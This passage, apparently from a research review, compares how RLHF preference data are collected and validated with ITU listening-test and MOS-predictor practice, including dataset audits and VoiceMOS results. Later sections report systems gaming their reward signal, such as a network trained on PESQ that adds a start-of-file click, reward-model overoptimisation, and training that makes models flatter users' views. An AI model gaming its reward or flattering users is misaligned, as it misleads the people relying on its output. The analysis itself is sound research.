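Another OpenAI project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), generally gave 5% of tasks to ten raters each. On 1,000 tasks, this adds 450 ratings, a 45% increase, compared with 20% for the 2019 arrangement of five raters on 5% of questions. The larger overlap gives more information about each shared task, but it is expensive if the developer mainly wants to compare raters.

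### Anthropic's data and Llama 2

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released about 170,000 comparisons of conversations, some collected to make a chatbot more helpful and others to make it less harmful. Researchers have used the dataset heavily, partly because it was large and free. Each record contains two conversations, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It has no rater ID, no timestamp and no record of which answer appeared first, so researchers cannot use the files to measure position bias or check whether a few raters produced most of the judgments.

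Bai and colleagues did not select raters by agreement, and later found that crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers about 63% of the time. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts that 63% with 76% for OpenAI and describes both as agreement among annotators. But agreement between a researcher and a rater is a different measurement from agreement between two raters, and the two companies' tasks also differed. An agreement rate, like a MOS, should be reported with a description of who judged what.

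Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked how much better their choice was. The data arrived in weekly batches, and Meta used newer versions of the model to write later answers so that the reward model would learn from current ones. Pooling the batches carries the risk described earlier, because the quality of the answers changed between them. Meta published the totals for each batch but not the comparisons, so outsiders cannot check whether its raters' standards changed too.

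### PRISM, HelpSteer and public arenas

PRISM is much easier to examine. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and released an anonymous code for each participant, survey answers, and the times of their conversations. Ghafouri and colleagues used these data to find people who had rated the same answer differently. However, the repeated ratings were accidental, because participants wrote their own prompts.

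According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a fuller check requires a dataset with items repeated in different sessions, equivalent items in different words, a random order of presentation, and information about the raters with several items on each quality being measured. The last requirement helps detect people who understand "helpful" differently. PRISM's surveys provide some of that information, but accidental repeats are a poor substitute for planned ones.

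NVIDIA's HelpSteer series has moved towards more raters per pair. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* files include individual preferences and written reasons as well as an overall result, so researchers can study disagreement rather than only the average. Scale AI and Translated managed the raters. NVIDIA reports that both companies obtained raters' consent and took several measures to stop them from using language models. Its statement on human subjects does not name those measures, so readers cannot judge whether the measures would catch someone who pasted a pair into a chatbot.

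The same statement covers working conditions in more detail than most. Scale AI's workers have a support team and an anonymous hotline, and Translated's workers can appeal against bad reviews. The statement refers to frameworks for fair pay but gives no hourly rate. NVIDIA also removed potentially unsafe prompts before anyone rated the answers. This protected the raters, but it left the dataset with little information about how people want a model to handle such requests.

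In 2023, the team behind the public Chatbot Arena released 33,000 conversations with votes, each with an anonymous user code and a timestamp. About 13,000 users contributed an average of roughly 2.5 votes each, far too few to measure most people's consistency, even with the codes. Arena visitors are volunteers who ask their own questions, so there is no training, quota or common set of items.

The lack of training is partly deliberate. An arena is meant to record what ordinary visitors prefer, and instructions from experts could change those preferences. Gold items would be awkward to add, since a visitor who came to ask about a recipe would have to judge answers to someone else's question. An occasional identical or repeated pair would be easier to add, because the site could draw both answers from one model without telling the visitor.

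Some small studies from 2026 used controls that the large collections do not describe. JudgmentBench compared the same legal answers at different lengths, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten people repeat comparisons after three days. Such controls are easier to organise for ten volunteers than for thousands of contractors in several countries, but a large project could apply them to a small random sample of its work.

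### Preference data for speech and music

Developers of speech and music generators would presumably borrow the most from listening tests. The 2026 study of customer-service speech borrowed balanced orders, attention checks and a limit on comparisons per session.

SongEval, a music dataset released in 2025, follows ITU practice less closely. Sixteen people with musical backgrounds rated its 2,399 complete songs. Using experienced listeners follows the ITU's advice, but the raters judged five qualities of each song, such as structure and memorability, whereas MUSHRA allows only one attribute per trial. The songs total more than 140 hours and average about three and a half minutes, far longer than the 12 seconds the ITU prefers.

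Although a ten-second excerpt is enough to reveal a codec's distortion, judging a song's structure takes a longer recording. But the longer recordings make fatigue harder to avoid. Even with one rater per song, 140 hours split among 16 raters would be nearly nine hours each, before any repeats. With several raters per song, the load would be several times larger, so session length is an important detail.

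Music Arena, a public site introduced in 2025, lets people enter a description and compare two generated pieces. It records how people listened as well as how they voted, so an analyst can separate a vote cast after two seconds from one cast after a full hearing. This resembles P.808's requirement that workers play every clip. The analyst still cannot confirm that the visitor used decent headphones or sat in a quiet room.

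Researchers can include a degraded copy of a clip or play the same clip twice even when testing newly generated songs, which have no original to hide among the versions.

### Where preference datasets do better

The results of a MUSHRA test strictly apply only to listeners like those who took it. PRISM's 1,500 participants cannot represent the world either, but researchers can use their answers and backgrounds to study whether people in different countries want different things from a chatbot. Codec tests seldom need that comparison because they measure closeness to an original.

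The prompts can also be more realistic than the excerpts in a listening test, which experts choose to reveal faults. Of the 33,207 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 26,584 (80%) came from customers and the rest from the raters. OpenAI limited each organisation to about 200 prompts and kept different organisations in the training and test sets, which reduced the chance that one heavy user's habits would shape the result. Arena prompts are more realistic still, because voters judge answers to their own questions and know what they wanted.

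Preference datasets are also easier to reuse. Other researchers can reanalyse hundreds of thousands of published choices, as several studies in earlier sections did. Audio collections such as *ODAQ* include individual ratings as well, but a laboratory can satisfy the MUSHRA standard by reporting only summary statistics.

### The audit

The table covers Chatbot Arena's 2023 release and two OpenAI collections with detailed published procedures. "Partly" means the developers left out an important detail or applied the control to only part of the work. The last column names other projects that provide an example.

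| Control | OpenAI summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) | Chatbot Arena (2023) | Example elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater training | Reported | Partly | Not reported | OpenAI's 2019 project, for trusted workers |
| Screening rule | Partly | Reported | Not reported | Customer-service speech study |
| Gold items | Partly | Partly | Not reported | OpenAI's 2019 project |
| Repeated items for one rater | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
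| Identical pairs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| Shared items across batches | Partly | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| Randomised order | Not reported | Not reported | Partly | Customer-service speech study |
| Length control | Reported | Partly | Partly | JudgmentBench |
| Session limits | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Customer-service speech study |
| Labels per item | Reported | Reported | Reported | *HelpSteer3-Preference* |
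| Released rater identities | Reported | Not reported | Reported | PRISM |
| Released timestamps | Not reported | Not reported | Reported | PRISM |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. The summarisation project gets "partly" for its screening rule because the researchers did not publish the pass mark. Both OpenAI projects get "partly" for gold items because the researchers compared raters' answers with their own but do not describe mixing in unmarked pairs that had an undisputed answer. To control length, the summarisation team used only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. The InstructGPT team only instructed raters to mark down rambling answers, and Chatbot Arena did not control the length of answers but later corrected its rankings for it.

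None of the three collections has identical pairs, repeated items or session limits. Only the summarisation project has anything like items shared across batches, and it repeated a type of comparison instead of fixed pairs. Developers more often report who the raters were and how many labels were collected, which they need to know to run and pay for the work.

Developers could still fill some of the gaps. Their software probably recorded the position of each answer, the time of each vote and an account number for each rater, so they could release these data with anonymous codes in place of the account numbers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that logs showing which tasks went to which rater are often missing too, though the company may still have them. Developers can add repeated and identical pairs only while they are still collecting ratings.

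## Training a predictor on the ratings, and whether cleaner ratings help

A preference dataset collected without proper controls can still train a good model if the errors in its labels cancel out. Telephone engineers faced the same issue when they built programs to predict listeners' scores, and they have checked such programs against separate listening tests for more than two decades.

### From PESQ to neural predictors

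PESQ, or P.862, predicts the score that listeners would give to speech sent over a telephone network. ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) designed it for ordinary handsets and speech codecs. It compares a degraded recording with the clean original in four steps:

1. It matches the two recordings in level and timing.
2. It converts both into an approximation of what the ear perceives.
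3. It adds up the audible differences.
4. It converts the total into a predicted MOS.

The ITU deleted PESQ in January 2024 and referred users to its successor, P.863, known as POLQA. Like PESQ, POLQA needs the original recording. According to the ITU's *Perceptual objective listening quality prediction*, POLQA covers bandwidths from old telephone speech to the full range of hearing, and predicts the result of an ACR test.

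Most researchers have kept using PESQ, partly because free software for it is easy to find. Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025), in *Navigating PESQ*, found more than 4,600 search results for PESQ from 2024 and just over 100 for POLQA. Many of those researchers probably use a version with a known mistake. In 2018 the ITU acknowledged that PESQ's filter for wideband speech was wrong and made its scores about 0.8 points too low on average. The correction hardly changes the correlation with listeners' scores, so a study can ignore it if it only ranks systems, but not if it quotes a PESQ score as if it were a MOS.

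Text-to-speech output has no original recording to compare with, so neural MOS predictors score the synthetic clip alone. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, then train it on clips with known scores. They build reward models similarly, starting with a language model and training it on choices instead of scores.

### How P.1401 tests a predictor

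P.1401, ITU's *Methods, metrics and procedures for statistical evaluation, qualification and comparison* (2020), covers how to compare predictions with listening-test results. Its main measures are the typical size of the error, the correlation with listeners' scores, and the share of predictions that are badly wrong. It also includes tests of whether one predictor is significantly better than another.

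Different groups of listeners use the scale differently, so the analyst can first fit a line or simple curve that converts the predictions to each test's scale. A predictor that scores every clip 0.5 points too high then loses nothing. Listeners' averages are also uncertain, and one of the measures allows for this:

counted error = max(0, |listeners' MOS − predicted MOS| − margin of error)

If listeners rate a clip 3.4, with a margin of error of 0.2, a prediction of 3.7 counts as an error of only 0.1, and a prediction of 3.5 counts as correct.

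The standard's advice on choosing a predictor covers the predictor's worst results and its performance in each experiment, as well as an overall figure. An average can obscure poor performance in one experiment. For example, correlations of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40 average a respectable 0.77, but the predictor is nearly useless for the kind of speech in the third experiment. A companion document, ITU's *Guidance for the development of machine-learning-based solutions for QoS/QoE prediction* (2022), covers the choice of training and test data and overtraining, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data.

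### What the VoiceMOS challenges found

Huang (2025) points out in *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* that listening tests differ in their speakers, listeners, range of systems and sometimes instructions. A predictor can therefore learn one test very well and still fail on the next. The VoiceMOS Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2022, has measured the size of this problem. Teams predict the MOS of synthetic or processed speech, and the organisers mainly compare the predicted ranking of the systems with the listeners' ranking.

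| Task | Were ratings from the same test available for training? | Best rank correlation | Average of the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, English speech | Yes | 0.94 | – |
| 2022, Chinese speech | Yes, for 136 clips | 0.98 | – |
| 2023, French speech, first test | No | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 2023, French speech, second test | No | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 2023, converted singing | No | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 2023, noisy and cleaned speech | No, but from a similar test | 0.95 | 0.63 |
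| 2024, best quarter of the English systems | No | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 2024, best eighth of the English systems | No | 0.95 | 0.71 |

Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) report in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* that ratings were harder to predict for new speakers, listeners and systems, although the overall results look excellent. For *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2023*, Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected most of the predictions before anyone knew the listeners' scores. No team did well on every task with the same model and training data. Three teams did much better on the second French test than on the first, while two others and both of the organisers' baseline systems did much worse. Teams had relevant training data for the noisy-speech task, but several misjudged two noise-removal programs that were absent from that data.

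One of the three tasks in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) kept the clips from 2022 and changed only the listening test. Cooper and Yamagishi had asked new listeners to rate the clips without the weaker systems, and leaving those systems out had lowered many scores. The baseline predictor, trained on the original ratings, was typically off by about a full point for the best quarter of the systems, with a rank correlation of 0.75. For the best eighth, the correlation fell to 0.61. The systems that teams found hardest to rank had all appeared in the training data, so unfamiliar voices were not the cause. Two teams did far better than the rest on the best quarter, which shows that a predictor can handle a new context, but most teams' predictors did not.

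A similar problem appeared in 2025, when the organisers added music and other sounds and renamed the competition. *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which teams trained predictors on ratings from three listening tests, each with recordings at a single sampling rate, and then predicted the ratings in a test that mixed all three rates. They made the largest errors on recordings at the lowest rate, which contain no sound above 8 kHz. Such a recording may sound fine among others like it but dull beside recordings that include higher frequencies. The evidence is limited because only 20 listeners took part and only four systems used the lowest rate.

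### How developers validate reward models

Most developers validate a reward model on held-out pairs from the same collection as its training data. They count how often the model gives the higher reward to the answer the rater chose. This is like the 2022 VoiceMOS tasks, because the raters, instructions and answering models are the same in training and testing.

A reward model's accuracy is also hard to interpret because raters disagree. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs. If every pair divides raters to the same degree, the more popular answer in each pair gets about 84% of the votes, so a perfect reward model would match a rater's vote 84% of the time. But if raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would match only 73% of the time. A developer who has only one vote per pair cannot tell which limit applies.

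To test whether InstructGPT's reward models could predict the choices of new raters, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted new raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. The drop is small, but all the raters had passed the same selection and followed the same instructions, so the result may not hold for raters selected or instructed differently.

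Public benchmarks test reward models on different material. *RewardBench 2*, which Saumya Malik and colleagues released in 2025, uses new prompts from people and tests whether reward models can pick the best of several answers. Models scored about 20 percentage points lower than on the first RewardBench. The scores predicted fairly well how useful a reward model would be for selecting answers, but a high score did not guarantee good results when developers trained a language model against that reward model. There seems to be no equivalent of P.1401 that requires a reward model to predict several separately collected sets of human choices.

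### What happens when a system trains against the predictor

A predictor can rank existing systems correctly and still fail on a system that has learned to raise its score. de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, demonstrated this with noise-removal software. They trained one network to keep its output close to the clean recording and another to get the highest possible PESQ score. PESQ and POLQA gave opposite verdicts:

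| Recording | PESQ | POLQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated noisy speech | 1.97 | 3.11 |
| Network trained to match the clean recording | 2.78 | 3.87 |
| Network trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 |

Ten audio experts then rated ten samples without knowing which system had produced them. They rated the network trained on PESQ lowest, below the untreated noise, probably because it added high-pitched sounds. Its PESQ score would have placed it among the best systems available.

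Another network in the study learned to put a loud click at the start of each recording. The researchers got the same benefit without a network by replacing the first sample of a noisy recording with one large number. This raised the average PESQ score to 3.46, enough for fourth place on a public leaderboard at the time. The click caused an error in the step that matches the two recordings in level, and a later step excluded it because it came at the edge. The trick does not follow the ITU's recommendation to start recordings with half a second of silence.

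The researchers largely fixed this weakness by changing how the software estimates level, and the new scores still correlated at 0.97 with ordinary PESQ. The high-pitched sounds exploited a different weakness, which this change did not fix. The researchers built these networks as extreme cases to find such weaknesses, and they note that another training run might not exploit the same ones. But Torcoli and colleagues found a similar problem in a listening test of more ordinary systems. In their comparisons, PESQ usually correlated with listeners' scores at 0.73 to 0.85, but at only 0.28 in a test that included a system optimised on PESQ.

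Reward models fail in a similar way. In its 2020 summarisation project, OpenAI optimised models more and more strongly against a reward model. People liked the summaries better at first, then less, and eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to the summaries people liked least. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons the large one had labelled, then optimised against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising after the large model's score had begun to fall. Research summarised by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found related failures in direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model.

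POLQA revealed the problem with the PESQ-trained network because POLQA is built differently from PESQ, although it could score only about 56% of the files. A second reward model may be a less useful check on the first. If both models learned from raters who favour long answers, both will reward length, so they can agree and still be wrong.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a software fault reverses 20% of the labels at random. A then gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the labels. Its lead is smaller, but it still correctly ranks above B.

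The reward gap shrinks too, from 0.41 to 0.24. Larger gaps shrink by more. If 99% of people prefer A, the faulty labels show 79%, and the gap falls from 4.6 to about 1.35. A reward model trained on these labels can learn which answer is better but will underestimate how much better it is.

Now suppose that the labels are recorded perfectly, but B is longer and raters favour length. A's real lead is 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which again would give it 60% of the votes. The length of B adds 0.6 to B's side:

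P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.4 − 0.6))) = 45%

The worse answer now wins. The table shows how often the majority would favour A as the number of independent labels grows:

| Labels | 20% reversed at random | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66% | 37% |
| 101 | 89% | 16% |
| 1,001 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.1% |

Collecting more labels reduces random error but not systematic error, so it makes a wrong ranking caused by the preference for length more certain. Halving that preference would give A about 52% of the votes and restore the right order.

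Training magnifies the difference. With clean labels and the penalty λ described earlier set to 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55. With random reversals, it multiplies them by about 11, and the developer could recover most of the lost effect by lowering the penalty to 0.06. With the preference for length, training divides the odds by about 7, and the lower penalty would divide them by about 28.

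Better statistics alone may not remove the bias. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss models that estimate each rater's habits separately, which can correct for one rater who favours length much more than the others. If every rater favours length equally, there is no unbiased rater to compare them with, so the developer needs outside information, such as pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

Flattery may be a more serious example than length. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe earlier research that found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. They also cite an analysis of when training makes a model agree with users more often. Roughly, this happens if, among the answers the model already tends to give, those that agree with the user tend to get higher reward. A slight preference for agreement among raters is enough to cause this.

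### Experiments with noisier and cleaner labels

Researchers can test the effect of noise by corrupting labels on purpose. Yang Gao, Dana Alon and Donald Metzler did this on summarisation and dialogue tasks in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). In some cases, a 10-point increase in the percentage of wrong labels reduced the trained model's win rate by 30 points. Removing the pairs a model was least confident about helped considerably with some, but not all, types of noise.

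That is a much larger effect than the arithmetic above would suggest, because a real dataset has a limited number of labels spread over many different pairs. David Rolnick and colleagues (2017) found neural networks more tolerant of wrong labels. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, and the networks could still reach more than 90% accuracy. But digits have clear right answers, and the random labels did not consistently favour any wrong one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also note that networks often cope with random label errors, but that standard training does not remove errors that lean in a consistent direction.

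Filtering has also had mixed results. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Binghai Wang and colleagues used several reward models to estimate how strongly each pair in a dataset supported its recorded label. Training a reward model on the weakest fifth of the pairs made it worse, but training on only the strongest tenth did not give the best result. The clearest pairs may do little to help a model learn to judge close ones.

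This is a reason to be cautious about *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which kept only strong preferences. Wang and colleagues also filtered preference pairs rather than raters, and the effect of removing inconsistent raters is still unknown. No published experiment seems to have collected the same preference data with and without a full set of listening-test controls and then compared the models trained on each.

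The audio challenges provide some indirect evidence. In VoiceMOS 2023, teams that trained on one large collection of synthetic speech did worse on the French and singing tasks than teams that used more varied sources. In one of the 2025 tasks, models rated the production quality, complexity, enjoyment and usefulness of recordings. The baseline had learned from 500 hours of labelled audio, while most teams used only a public set of 2,950 clips, each rated by ten trained raters. Most teams beat the baseline. This shows that a much larger dataset was not enough to win, but not that the smaller one was better, because the models also differed in design.

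### Are more labels cheaper than better ones?

If errors are random, a developer can compensate by buying more labels. Distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split at the usual 95% confidence level takes about 96 error-free labels. If 20% of labels are reversed, it takes about 267, or 2.8 times as many. At $0.50 each, those 267 labels cost about $133. Checks that prevented every reversal would therefore save money only if each clean label, including the checks, cost less than about $1.39. If 10% of labels were reversed, the limit would be about $0.78. Cheap checks such as gold pairs would probably save more than they cost, but hiring an expert for every comparison would not.

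In *Don't Label Twice* (2024), Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt proved that, with a fixed budget of noisy labels, the best way to find the better of two programs that sort items into two classes is to label more items once each, rather than label fewer items several times and take a majority vote. This fits OpenAI's decision to collect mostly single labels for its summaries. But the proof concerns comparing programs rather than training them, and it does not cover errors that consistently favour the worse program.

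More labels may also bring diminishing returns. In OpenAI's summarisation project, doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. A developer in that position might gain more from a larger model than from more ratings or cleaner ones.

Controls are easiest to justify for errors that raters share. Randomising the order of answers takes almost no effort, and repeating a small sample of pairs takes little. Ghafouri and colleagues do not settle how much checking a developer needs, but a developer does not have to check every label fully to find a bias that affects the whole dataset.

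### AI feedback and checkable rewards

Developers can also replace human raters with an AI model that compares the answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained one summarising model on human preferences and another on an AI's preferences. People preferred the human-trained model to the original 73% of the time, and the AI-trained model to the original 71% of the time. When they compared the two trained models directly, they had no preference overall. With AI preferences, 88% of answers were judged harmless, compared with 76% with human preferences.

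This is strong evidence that human labels are not always worth their extra cost. It is weaker evidence against better human labels, because the experiment used existing human data and did not test stricter collection. A mixture of human and AI labels may work best. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Lester James Miranda and colleagues trained a program to decide whether to send each pair to people or an AI. Reward models trained on the resulting mixture scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI preferences. Human feedback helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

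Some tasks do not require preference ratings because a program can check the answer, such as whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. DeepSeek used rewards based on such checks to train R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. In its first experiments, DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because the model in training might exploit them. It still used preference-based reward models in the final stage, to train for general helpfulness and harmlessness. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human preferences may become less central, but argue that they still matter for safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

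Checkable rewards can also miss part of what people want. PESQ is calculated exactly, by comparing audio with the correct recording, yet the networks trained on it produced audio that scored well and sounded terrible. Similarly, code that passes every test might be unreadable or work only for the cases the tests cover.

Developers who use AI feedback also need human ratings, to check whether the AI's preferences are any good. When Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced AI judges for chatbots in 2023, their main evidence was that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. AlpacaEval's correction for length also relied on human votes. It raised the correlation between the AI judge's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

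That comparison is only as reliable as the votes. If Arena voters favour long answers, an AI judge that matched them perfectly would favour long answers too. A developer can test a judge more directly with pairs in which the better answer is known without a vote, such as a correct solution and a copy of the same length that contains an arithmetic error.
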